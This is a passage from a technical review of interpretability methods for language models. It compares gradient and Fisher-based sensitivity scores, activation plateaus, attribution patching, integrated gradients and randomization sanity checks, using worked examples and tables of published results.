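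They also tried the output matrix H at earlier layers without carrying it back through the Jacobian. This produced 1.35 to 2.7 times as much off-target divergence as G in GPT-2 Small and 1.4 to 3.6 times as much in Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-8B had too few usable cases to tell. At three of the four layers in GPT-2 Small, H did worse than no correction. The geometry of the softmax therefore isn't enough without the Jacobian. The benefit of including the Jacobian tended to grow towards the output, even though it covers fewer layers there, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why.

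These results are evidence that G can predict which of two steps will disturb the output less, even for steps large enough to change a verb. The meaning comes entirely from the probe, which Wang and colleagues built from known word pairs, so the results give no meaning to G's eigenvectors. Using the same matrix with a different probe would change a different concept.

The measure of side effects, off-target divergence, also misses unwanted changes among verb forms. It covers only the other tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. A method that turned "maintain" into "operates" instead of "maintains" could therefore change the sentence's meaning without any penalty. Wang and colleagues argue that the measure captures most of the unwanted change, but this assumes that the verb pairs hold little of the probability, even though they selected prompts where verb forms held most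 of it.

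## Do local scores predict the effect of larger changes?

Local scores predict the effect of small changes to an activation very accurately. They can fail badly for changes as large as the difference between two ordinary activations, because a model's response often stays almost flat for some distance and then rises steeply.

### How accurate is the quadratic formula?

Picozzi tested the formula KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ in 11 models from six families, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Picozzi changed the activations at points a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each network, computing G before each change. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the measured divergence was between 0.948 and 1.224 times the predicted divergence, with a median ratio of 1.000.

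All these pushes were small, so the test mainly confirms that the derivation holds in real networks and that G was calculated correctly. Picozzi's removal of sparse-autoencoder features was a harder test because removing a feature is a finite change. The high rank correlation in that experiment shows that the formula put the removals in nearly the right order, but not that it predicted the size of their effects accurately, since the correlation would be the same if every prediction were five times too small.

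The three-token model shows how the error grows with the length of a push. The table covers pushes along the first axis from (0, 0), where all three tokens are equally likely.

| Length of push | Predicted KL divergence | True KL divergence | Prediction too large by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.082 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.309 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.04 | 28% |
| 5 | 8.33 | 3.91 | 113% |

The formula can also underestimate the effect of a change, giving a value 12 times too small when this model is pushed from a confident prediction back to a three-way tie.

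Wang and colleagues derived a radius within which the formula is guaranteed to be accurate. Suppose its error is at most C‖δ‖³ for every push shorter than some length r₀, and let m be the smallest eigenvalue of G in the subspace under study. The predicted divergence is then at least ½ m‖δ‖², so the error is at most a fraction η of the prediction whenever

‖δ‖ ≤ min(r₀, ηm / 2C)

This guarantee is usually far too conservative, because it combines the least sensitive direction with the largest error in any direction. In the three-token model, m is 0.0089 and C is about 0.026 for pushes shorter than 1, so the guaranteed radius for an error of at most 10% is about 0.017. But along the first axis, the error stays below 10% for pushes up to about 1.2 long, which is about 70 times as far.

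Wang and colleagues compared the guaranteed radius with the length of steering steps in a synthetic softmax model, where they could compute everything exactly. In three versions of the model, the median step was 82, 288 and 1,183 times the radius. The median cosine between their Fisher-based direction and the exact best direction was still at least 0.997. So G can give nearly the best direction even when the step is too long for the guarantee on its divergence estimate to apply.

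This result may not carry over to a trained transformer, where the response can change much more abruptly. Wang and colleagues recomputed G after every step in their steering experiments on GPT-2 Small, so those experiments are better evidence for a chain of short local predictions than for one long extrapolation.

### Activation plateaus

An *activation plateau* is a region around a normal activation where perturbations barely change later layers. Heimersheim and Mendel reported plateaus in GPT-2 in 2024. Later that year, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues developed ways to locate the edges of these plateaus in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*.

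Giglemiani and colleagues ran 1,000 ten-token prompts through GPT-2 Small. At an early layer, they moved the last token's activation towards a target in 100 steps of length 0.5. After each step, they ran the remaining layers and recorded how far the final layer's activation had moved. This distance typically rose slowly and linearly, then jumped. They defined the location of the jump as the step where the distance rose fastest. To measure how flat a plateau was, they recorded the step at which the distance first passed 20.

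They measured the distance between final-layer activations because plots of the KL divergence obscure the plateau. The divergence has a slope of zero at the starting point in any smooth network, so its curve begins flat even without a plateau. If the network responded linearly, the distance would rise in proportion to the push, so a flat stretch followed by a jump is easy to recognise.

When the target was the activation from another prompt, the steepest point came after 41 steps on average, or a distance of about 21. This was roughly halfway to the target, since the targets were about 40 away on average. When the target was a random point with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the steepest point came after 52 steps.

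A derivative measures the slope at the starting point, so it doesn't reflect a sharp change in slope farther out. Suppose a push along direction A moves the final activation by 0.2 per unit up to a length of 20 and by 5 per unit beyond it, while a push along direction B moves it by 0.5 per unit throughout. The derivative at the starting point is larger for B, but a push of length 30 moves the activation by 54 along A and by 15 along B.

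| Length of push | Change along A | Change along B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 20 | 4 | 10 |
| 30 | 54 | 15 |

The squared sensitivity at the starting point is 0.04 for A and 0.25 for B, so a local score ranks B above A. But at a length of 30, A has 3.6 times the effect of B. Higher derivatives would not help, because the response along A is exactly linear near the starting point, so all its higher derivatives there are zero.

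Plateaus also depend on where the push starts. Giglemiani and colleagues found flatter plateaus around real activations than around random points. They also built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder features, matching how often the features were active and the angles between them. Moving towards these activations had nearly the same effect as moving towards real ones, but the plateaus around them were less pronounced than around real ones. A sensitivity score computed at an averaged or heavily steered activation may therefore differ from one computed at an activation the model produces by itself.

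### Early experiments on sensitive directions

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that moving an activation towards another real activation changed GPT-2's output sooner than moving it towards a random point, which suggested that the model is more sensitive to directions it uses. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found a flaw in this comparison.

The direction from an activation x towards a target x′ is x′ − x, so moving x along it removes part of x and adds part of x′. Lee and Heimersheim replaced it with the difference between two other activations, x₁ − x₂, which doesn't contain x. They called such differences *mixture* directions because, if activations are sums of features, each difference is a mixture of feature directions.

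They pushed activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small by lengths of up to 101, somewhat more than the average distance of 82 between two real activations, and averaged the KL divergence in the output over about 2 million tokens. Directions that removed part of the original activation had a larger effect than mixtures. Mixtures of real activations had almost the same effect as mixtures of random points with the same mean and covariance. The apparent advantage of real activations therefore probably came from subtracting the original activation. Giglemiani and colleagues also defined directions as target minus starting point, so the gap between 41 and 52 steps in their experiment may have the same cause.

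The new baseline also weakened Wes Gurnee's earlier conclusion that the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders are pathological. Gurnee had found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the output much more than a random push of the same length. But his random pushes were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Compared with mixtures, the errors no longer looked unusually harmful. At layer 6 they had nearly the same effect as a mixture, although the match varied considerably from layer to layer.

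Directions from sparse autoencoders affected the output more than completely random directions, but not always more than mixtures. Autoencoders that used fewer features at a time produced directions with larger effects. Lee and Heimersheim also tested *end-to-end* autoencoders, whose training penalises changes to the model's output as well as the use of many features. The feature directions from these autoencoders had no greater effect than those from ordinary ones. When pushes followed their reconstruction errors, the divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply, so a test that uses only short pushes can be misleading.

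Their discussion also mentions Jack Lindsey's finding that removing an autoencoder feature from an activation affected the model much more than doubling the feature. These two changes have the same length and opposite signs, so the quadratic formula ½ δᵀGδ gives them the same score. The formula therefore cannot explain the difference, even if it ranks removals correctly relative to one another.

### The exponent test

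Local scores can still rank directions correctly when the response has a plateau. Suppose the response to a push v is F(vᵀAv), where A is proportional to the local sensitivity matrix and F stays nearly flat and then rises steeply. A local score would then badly underestimate the effect of a long push, but it would still rank pushes of equal length correctly. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether responses in real models have this quadratic form.

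Their motivation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. An active feature then produces a small false signal along many other feature directions. Hänni and colleagues argued in 2024 that a network computing with such features must suppress this noise but preserve the real features. If so, a push along one feature direction should end the plateau sooner than a push of the same length along a mixture of features.

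Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the activation's length constant by rotating it instead of adding a vector. If a is the activation and u is a unit vector perpendicular to it, a rotation by the angle α gives

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ u

They usually rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. For each angle, they took the median over 30 short prompts. The *plateau-breaking angle* is the smallest angle at which this median passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses.

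They then rotated towards mixtures of two perpendicular directions, cos(φ)u₁ + sin(φ)u₂, with φ running from 0° (only the first direction) to 90° (only the second). If the plateau-breaking angles for the separate directions are α₁ and α₂, their model for the angle α of a mixture is

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

The exponent p measures how much mixtures differ from pure directions. Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ corrects for any difference in sensitivity between the two directions. If both directions break the plateau at the same angle, the sine of the angle for an even mixture is larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p) than for either direction alone.

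| Exponent p | Extra rotation an even mixture needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | None |
| 2.3 | 5% |
| 3 | 12% |
| No upper limit | 41% |

With p = 2, an even mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction. In the limit of large p, the response depends only on the direction that contributes most.

They tested six kinds of direction in Gemma-2-9B. A *contrastive* direction is the average difference between activations for paired prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The contrastive directions covered 14 concepts such as gender and wealth, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. *Random-difference* directions served as a control. Each averages the differences between 30 unrelated pairs of activations, so it has realistic statistics but no shared meaning.

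| Kind of direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
| Random difference | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

The evidence is strongest for contrastive directions. Their exponent was also above 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It stayed above 2 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim added vectors instead of rotating, changed the layers or the threshold, or measured the KL divergence of the output. Across all these variations, the mean exponent was between 2.24 and 2.63. The evidence for MELBO directions is weaker because the interval for their exponent nearly reaches 2 and overlaps those of the controls.

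They also rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions gradually towards random ones, and the exponent p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. To measure p for true features, they used a small denoising network whose feature directions they knew. There, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions, and between 2.3 and 2.6 along test directions that had a cosine of about 0.8 with them. The values in language models could therefore be low because contrastive directions only approximate the real features. But the denoising network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so we can't infer from it how large p is for the real features in language models.

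### Why a quadratic form gives an exponent of 2

Suppose the response depends on vᵀAv, and the plateau breaks when this quantity reaches a fixed level. Take a push with components x and y along two perpendicular directions that don't interact, so that vᵀAv = A₁₁x² + A₂₂y². If the plateau breaks at length s₁ along the first direction alone and at s₂ along the second, then for any mixture it breaks when

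(x/s₁)² + (y/s₂)² = 1

This is the earlier equation with p = 2. It holds for any matrix A, including the pullback Fisher matrix G, and any increasing function F.

A quadratic form also cannot single out more directions than there are dimensions. Take three features in a plane, at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°. If a quadratic form makes the response equally sensitive to all three, it makes the response equally sensitive to every direction in the plane, so the features don't stand out. If it makes the response more sensitive to some features than others, the response is also more sensitive to mixtures of the top features than to the lowest ones. For example, if three perpendicular features have sensitivities of 4, 4 and 1, an even mixture of the first two has a sensitivity of 4, which is higher than the third feature's. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that error correction under superposition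 requires p to be above 2.

A derivative can't reveal an exponent p above 2. For a very short push δ, the squared change in a later activation is approximately δᵀJᵀJδ, which is quadratic, so p would be 2 at a low enough threshold. Values above 2 appear only when the push is too large for this approximation to hold.

For two directions, an exponent of 2.3 means that a mixture needs only 5% more rotation than a quadratic form predicts. The difference could matter more for mixtures of many features. If their model holds for k equally sensitive directions, the push for an even mixture must be longer by a factor of k^(1/2 − 1/p), and p = 2.3 makes it 35% longer for 100 features. This extrapolates well beyond the pairs they tested.

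Their equation also leaves out interactions between the two directions. In general, vᵀAv contains a cross term 2A₁₂xy, which tilts the ellipse. A small negative cross term makes an even mixture harder to detect and can produce a fitted exponent of about 2.3 even though the response is exactly quadratic. They varied φ only from 0° to 90°, so each pair was tested with one combination of signs. Interactions of random sign should push about as many pairs below 2 as above it, so they can't easily explain a median of 2.30. Repeating the test with one direction reversed would show whether the cross term explains the high exponents, because the reversal flips the cross term's effect but leaves a true exponent unchanged.

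Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim offer other explanations for the plateaus. The model may have learned to be robust to small disturbances, or its later layers may pull unusual activations back towards the curved region where normal ones lie, without using fixed feature directions. They point out that the difference between contrastive directions and controls would remain under the first explanation. In preliminary experiments, they also searched for the directions with the highest exponents and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent is not enough to identify a feature.

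### Attribution patching

Activation patching takes a separate forward pass for each combination of layer and token position, so testing all of them in a 32-layer model with a 100-token prompt takes 3,200 passes.

*Attribution patching* estimates all these effects from one gradient calculation. If a is the original activation at a site, a′ is its replacement and f is the output of interest, such as the difference between two logits, then

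f(a′) − f(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇f(a)

The estimate takes two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradient at every site. Unlike a ranking by gradient alone, it includes the size of the replacement. However, if f is the KL divergence from the original output, its gradient at the starting point is zero, so the estimate is zero for every patch.

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, tested this kind of first-order estimate in GPT-2-style models. Their main prompt listed countries and capitals and ended with "The capital of Spain is". The output f was the logit of "Madrid" minus the logit of "London". They added vectors of different lengths to the residual stream and compared the change in f with the gradient's prediction.

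At one site in layer 7, the error relative to a straight line was mostly below 20% over the plotted range. The combined effect of two pushes was also close to the sum of their separate effects. Predictions generally matched measurements across sites and directions, but at one plotted site the response departed strongly from the prediction. At another site, the effect was so small that the relative error meant little. These results show that a linear range exists, but not that a typical patch falls within it, because they come from one narrow family of prompts and from pushes of chosen lengths and directions.

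### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

An attention head uses a softmax to divide its attention among earlier tokens. If one token receives nearly all of it, small changes in the attention scores hardly affect the attention weights, although a patch may move the attention entirely to another token.

Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 8 points higher. The first token receives 99.97% of the attention, and the slope of that share with respect to the score difference is only 0.0003. A patch that swaps the two scores changes the difference by −16. The linear estimate is that the first token loses about 0.5 percentage points of attention, but it actually loses 99.9. Attribution patching uses this linear estimate, so it would probably rate the patch as unimportant.

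Kramár, Lieberum, Shah and Nanda proposed a correction in 2024, in a method called AtP∗. When a patch changes the queries or keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention scores, AtP∗ recalculates the softmax with the patched vectors. It then uses the linear estimate only for the computation after the attention step. In the example, this gives the correct change in attention, and any remaining error comes from later in the network.

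AtP∗ also addresses cancellation, which can occur when an activation's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the effect through one later layer is −0.98, the gradient-based estimate is 0.02. A modest nonlinearity in either path could make the true effect many times larger than this estimate. AtP∗ repeats the backward pass with one layer's contribution to the gradient removed each time, then averages the absolute values of the results. Removing the layer that carries the −0.98 gives an estimate of 1.00, so the activation no longer looks unimportant. This takes about one extra backward pass per layer, far fewer passes than patching every site.

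### Integrated gradients

*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, replaces the gradient at the starting point with its average along the straight line from a to a′:

f(a′) − f(a) = (a′ − a) · ∫₀¹ ∇f(a + t(a′ − a)) dt

This equation is exact for a smooth function, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. In practice, researchers average the gradient at a limited number of evenly spaced points along the path. The estimates for the saturated attention head are as follows.

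| Method | Estimated loss of attention |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the starting point | 0.005 |
| Average over 2 points | 0.28 |
| Average over 5 points | 1.05 |
| Average over 10 points | 0.999 |
| True value | 0.999 |

The average works because some of the points lie in the middle of the path, where the head divides its attention and the slope is large. Similarly, if the path crosses the edge of a plateau, the average includes the steep part, unless there are too few points and a sharp edge falls between two of them.

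Integrating over ten points takes ten forward and backward passes instead of one. With a separate path for each of 3,200 sites, the total is 32,000 forward and backward passes, whereas patching every site directly takes only 3,200 forward passes. Integrating separately at each site is therefore useful mainly for dividing a known effect among many directions or neurons at that site.

A version that needs less computation moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other in steps and collects the gradients at every site at each step. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov used this approach in 2024 to find the parts of a model responsible for a task. It again takes about ten passes in total, but activations in the middle of the network do not move in a straight line, so the estimate for each site is no longer exact.

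Integrated gradients also depends on a path through activations that the model may never produce. A point halfway between two real activations can lie outside both of their plateaus, and the gradient there may reflect behaviour that never occurs on real inputs. The total change is still correct, but how the method divides it among directions depends on those intermediate points.

The share of a change in f that integrated gradients assigns to one component also differs from the effect of changing that component alone. Suppose f is the product of two numbers, and both change from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns half the increase in f to each number, although changing either one alone would leave f at 0.

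## When does sensitivity differ from functional influence?

Even an exact derivative can misrepresent a direction's role in a model's behaviour. It measures how one chosen output responds to a very small change in the activation along that direction, at one point and in one coordinate system. Functional influence also depends on how far the activation moves in practice, whether other components could perform the same function, and what counts as the output.

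### Directions the model hardly uses

If an output is y = 10u + v, its gradient is 10 for u and 1 for v, so a ranking by gradient puts u first. But if u typically varies by 0.01 from one input to the next and v by 1, then u changes y by only about 0.1, while v changes it by about 1. If the two vary independently, v accounts for 99% of the variance of y.

Multiplying each gradient by the usual size of its component's variation corrects the ranking. If the test sets a component to zero, the size of the component's average matters too. If u stayed close to 3 on every input, its variation would still hardly affect y, but setting it to zero would lower y by about 30. Replacing u with its average would change y by only about 0.1, because that removes only the variation.

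*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) seems to show the same mismatch on a large scale. Bell wanted to know whether noise could hide the text that a stored activation reveals, so he had to find which directions the model's prediction depends on. In each model, Bell took the last token's activation about halfway through the network and found the 128 directions that captured the most squared loss gradient over a sample of texts. Bell then either removed the activation's component in those directions or kept only that component, and ran the remaining layers. The table gives the median KL divergence from the original prediction, in nats.

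| Model | Texts used to find the directions | After removing the 128 | After keeping only the 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2,000 | 5.85 | 2.97 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,000 | 0.006 | 3.05 |
| Phi-2 | 2,000 | 0.023 | 1.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 200 | 0.065 | 5.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 200 | 0.201 | 10.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 200 | 0.058 | 8.85 |

In the newer models, removing the directions with the largest gradients hardly changed the prediction. Bell also exchanged components between 25 pairs of unrelated texts in Mistral-7B. Replacing one text's component along the 128 high-gradient directions with the other's left the most likely next token unchanged in 96% of cases. Exchanging everything outside those directions moved the prediction to within 0.59 nats of the other text's. Bell concludes that the content Mistral-7B uses for its prediction lies outside the high-gradient directions.

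However, the three largest models were probably not very sensitive to their 128 directions on the texts Bell used for testing. The directions captured more than 99% of the squared gradient in the 200 texts used to find them, but only 5–7% in another 200 texts, compared with about 3% for 128 random directions. Bell acknowledges this instability and treats the 99% figure as a property of the sample.

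Bell's noise experiment supports the same conclusion. Adding a little noise in every direction of Mistral-7B's activation changed the prediction by 0.119 nats. Adding noise only in directions outside the 128 changed it by 0.114 nats. If the 128 directions had accounted for 99% of the sensitivity on these texts, excluding them should have removed nearly all of the change, but it removed only about 4%.

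The results for the three largest models are therefore weak evidence that sensitive directions go unused. Removing 128 random directions out of more than 4,000 might do equally little damage, so the experiment needs that control. The exchange test needs it too, because "everything else" was 97% of Mistral-7B's dimensions. TinyLlama and Phi-2 are more promising cases because Bell used ten times as many texts to find their directions, but those directions need the same check on new text.

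In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, removing only the top 32 directions changed the model's prediction by 2.28 nats, so high-gradient directions can also be ones a model relies on heavily.

### Redundancy and compensation

Removing either of two components may leave a model's output unchanged even though removing both changes it. Suppose y = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1. Removing either input leaves y at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. The gradient is zero for both inputs, because a small change in either one leaves their sum above 1. Neither input therefore appears to matter, whether measured by its gradient or by ablating it alone.

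Removing components in groups reveals the dependence. A researcher can divide the credit between components by adding them in every possible order and averaging each one's contribution, which is called its *Shapley value*. Whichever input comes first raises y from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a credit of ½. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of components, so for larger models researchers must use a random sample of orders.

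Language models contain this kind of redundancy. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found attention heads that copy the correct name to the output. When they ablated these heads, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over. Ablation alone would have greatly understated the original heads' part in the normal computation.

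McGrath and colleagues described a similar response in 2023 and called it the *Hydra effect*. When they removed one attention layer, later layers changed their behaviour and partly compensated for the removal. An ablation score therefore describes the network after this partial compensation, as Khemais (2026) points out in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*. Khemais also cites work by Gong and colleagues on nine models, in which backup components that became active after an ablation distorted first-order importance scores.

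The gradient can also miss a component that has a backup, because the backup's response can cancel the component's direct effect. AtP∗ addresses this problem by changing the backward pass. For ablation, running the test both with and without later components held fixed separates a component's contribution from the rest of the network's ability to replace it.

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) rotated a small part of the activation by about 102 degrees at an early layer in ten instruction-tuned models. In all seven dense models, which use all their weights for every token, that part was within two degrees of its original direction near the end of the network. Guda interprets this as partial repair by the later layers, although apparent recovery can occur without repair.

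Growth of the residual stream could produce the same recovery without any repair. Rotating a component of length 1 by 102 degrees moves its tip by about 1.55. If later layers grow the component to a length of 60 and leave that displacement error unchanged, the remaining angle is about 1.5 degrees. To establish repair, a researcher would have to show that the error itself shrank, or that later layers wrote something different because of it.

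### Rankings that depend on the coordinates

A ranking by sensitivity depends on how the model stores its activations. If the three-token model stores the second entry of its activation at one-tenth of its size and scales it back up before computing the logits, the model's behaviour stays the same. But the squared sensitivity along that axis at (0, 0) rises from 0.0089 to 0.89, above the first axis's 0.667.

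Weighting sensitivity by the variance of the activations removes this dependence. In this example, the variance is 1 along the first axis and originally 4 along the second.

| Quantity | First axis | Second axis, original | Second axis, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared sensitivity | 0.667 | 0.0089 | 0.89 |
| Variance | 1 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Product | 0.667 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

Shrinking the entry tenfold divides its variance by 100 and multiplies its squared sensitivity by 100, so the product doesn't change.

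The same cancellation works for any invertible linear change of coordinates, including one that mixes the axes. Let the new activation be h′ = Ah, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the old activations. The new matrices are

G′ = A⁻ᵀ G A⁻¹ and Σ′ = A Σ Aᵀ

and their product is

G′Σ′ = A⁻ᵀ (GΣ) Aᵀ

The factors on either side, A⁻ᵀ and Aᵀ, are inverses of each other, so G′Σ′ has the same eigenvalues as GΣ. The corresponding directions solve

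G v = λ Σ⁻¹ v

If v solves this equation in the old coordinates, Av solves it in the new ones with the same λ, so the ranking of changes to the model is the same in either coordinate system. In effect, the method measures each push relative to the normal spread of activations rather than an arbitrary unit of length.

The covariance must come from the kind of inputs the claim is about, because activations vary differently on computer code than on poetry. Estimating it also takes enough data. If the estimated variance along a direction is nearly zero, Σ⁻¹ is very large along that direction, and small errors can dominate the result.

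Such calculations are often stabilised by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix, but this makes the result depend on the coordinates again. Picozzi measured this effect when using G to choose a steering direction. When the stabilising matrix changed along with the coordinates, the calculation recovered the original direction to within one part in a trillion. Replacing that matrix with the identity gave a substantially different direction.

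Comparisons between activations have the same weakness. In another test, Picozzi randomly stretched models' activation spaces without changing their outputs. Similarity scores between activations worsened steadily, while the similarity of the output distributions stayed constant to machine precision.

Ablation doesn't avoid the problem either. The standard method removes the component of h along v and keeps everything perpendicular to v, but stretching an axis changes which directions are perpendicular. If h now stands for the activation minus its average, a version that gives the same result in all linear coordinates is

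h − v (vᵀΣ⁻¹h) / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

### Effects beyond the next token

A direction may have no effect on the next token but affect a later one. Suppose a model writes two binary tokens, with log-odds u for the first and 3v for the second. At u = v = 0, the Fisher matrix for the first token is diag(0.25, 0), so v appears to have no effect. The Fisher matrix for both tokens together is diag(0.25, 2.25), so by this measure the output is nine times as sensitive to v as to u.

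The general formula uses the probability of the whole continuation. If g_k is the gradient of log p(y_k | earlier tokens) with respect to the activation, the Fisher matrix for n tokens is

F = E[(Σ_k g_k)(Σ_k g_k)ᵀ] = Σ_k E[g_k g_kᵀ]

The average is over continuations sampled from the model. Products of gradients from different tokens average to zero because each g_k averages to zero given the earlier tokens. The continuation's sensitivity is therefore the sum of the sensitivities at its tokens. To estimate it, a researcher can sample a continuation, add up its tokens' log-probabilities and run one backward pass. Long continuations need more samples because their gradients vary more.

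Guda provides evidence that different parts of the activation affect the text at different times. The analysis first sets aside the unembedding direction of the token that the model predicts. It then groups other directions by how much activations vary along them between prompts, starting with the most variable. Guda rotated one group at a time, about 70% of the way through the network, while ten instruction-tuned models continued short openings of stories. The averages in the second column exclude runs in which the text never changed.

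| Directions rotated | Average number of unchanged tokens | First token changed | Response became a different kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 | 1.2 | 64% | 42.3% |
| Next 16 | 5.6 | 28% | 8.8% |
| Next 33–51 | 6.5 | 23% | 6.5% |

Rotating the first group often turned a story into something else, such as advice about writing. Rotating the later groups usually produced a different story that diverged from the original after several tokens, so a test that recorded only the most likely first token would have missed most of these effects.

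However, the delay doesn't show that the later groups specifically control future tokens. Guda repeated the rotation at every token, so a change at the sixth token could be an immediate effect of the rotation there. If each token had a constant 28% chance of changing, an average of about 2.5 tokens would stay intact before the first change, compared with 0.6 for a 64% chance. So some of the difference in timing comes from a weaker disturbance at each step. Rotating the activation at only one position would isolate its delayed effects. The test should also compare full distributions, because probabilities can shift a lot before the most likely token changes.

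Guda argues more broadly that the next-token readout barely reflects some of a model's computation. The unembedding turns the final activation into logits in a single linear step, so the activation directly affects the next token only through its alignment with the unembedding rows. Guda finds that the part of the activation most closely related to this readout has few effective dimensions, and that their number doesn't grow with the model's width. The remaining directions align weakly with the readout, but the models cannot generate text without them.

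When Guda replaced this remainder at each step with its value from the previous token, the text had changed by the second token on every prompt in all ten models. Rotating the directions along which the remainder changed most from token to token made 92% of outputs incoherent, compared with 4% to 9% when Guda rotated the groups in the table. Guda therefore argues that evaluations based only on outputs cover a narrow part of what the model computes.

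These interventions show that weak alignment with the unembedding is a poor reason to dismiss a direction, but they are weaker evidence against the pullback Fisher matrix. At a middle layer, G = JᵀHJ accounts for how the later layers transform a push, so a direction can be almost perpendicular to the relevant unembedding rows and still have high sensitivity. Guda chose the groups by variance, not G, so the experiment doesn't show that G would have missed them. The remainder also contains thousands of dimensions, so replacing all of it is a very large change.

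Measuring sensitivity over a longer continuation still misses some internal computations. A model might track the number of characters in a line but use the count only if someone asks for it. On a prompt that doesn't ask, the direction that stores the count may have almost no effect on the output. To detect such a direction, one can measure sensitivity on prompts that require the stored information, or differentiate a later internal activation that depends on it.

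### Interventions outside the normal range

Some interventions create activations that the model never produces, and these can make an unused direction look important. Consider a network with three internal entries, a, b and c, and an input x that is either −1 or 1. The network sets a = x, b = 0 and c = x, and its output is

y = c + 3b

The output depends on the input only through c, because a has no effect on the output and b is always zero. The direction v points equally along a and b. Patching v when x = −1 replaces the activation's component along v with the component from x = 1. This adds 1 to both a and b, giving (0, 1, −1), and changes the output from −1 to 2.

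Patching v misleadingly suggests that v carries the input's sign to the output, because v combines a direction that varies but has no effect with another that has an effect but never varies. Patching a and b separately reveals the error, since neither patch changes y, but the gradient doesn't, since the derivative is 2.1 along v and 1 along c.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this illusion in 2023 and found examples in language models that were identifying names and recalling facts. Khemais notes that it can survive the usual tests of whether a direction is sufficient and necessary for a behaviour. A researcher who searches for the direction with the strongest patching effect is especially likely to find such a combination, because a direction can score highly even if it affects the output through a route the model doesn't normally use.

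Replacing a component's whole output with one from a similar prompt reduces the risk. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, chose each replacement from the ten prompts closest to the original in the strength of the model's answer and in how much each layer contributed to it. They also flagged components whose replacement changed the output by more than their theory allowed for a realistic substitute. No component in their factual-recall experiment crossed that limit. This safeguard is only partial, because a replacement can be normal on its own but unusual in combination with the rest of the network.

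### Explanations that survive randomizing the model

An explanation of what a model has learned should change if the model loses that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested this for methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, working from the output back towards the input, and compared the highlighted pixels before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels.

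When Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's upper layers, saliency maps made from ordinary gradients changed, but those made with guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals during the backward pass, stayed similar. The guided backpropagation maps looked convincing largely because they traced edges in the image, which requires little information about how the classifier works.

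A score for activation directions can fail in the same way. If an activation is (100, 1, 1) and the entries of its gradient have absolute values between 0.5 and 2, gradient times activation ranks the first entry highest by magnitude. Randomizing the later layers would change the gradient, but the first entry would still rank highest if the absolute values stayed in that range. The score may correctly describe the random network, where the first entry does have the largest first-order effect. But the first entry's high rank isn't evidence that training taught the later layers to use it.

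Later work questioned how much the randomization test proves. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder et al., 2023) showed that strongly active channels tend to remain influential after the layers above them are randomized, so a good explanation should keep some of its original pattern. It also showed that noisy, uninformative maps can easily pass the test. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2024) proposed averaging out such noise, and also proposed a version of the test that measures how much more complex an explanation becomes when the whole model is randomized.

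Similar checks now exist for language models. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the activations of random and trained transformers. The autoencoders' features received similar automated interpretability ratings in both cases. Recognisable features therefore do not by themselves show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned to compute.

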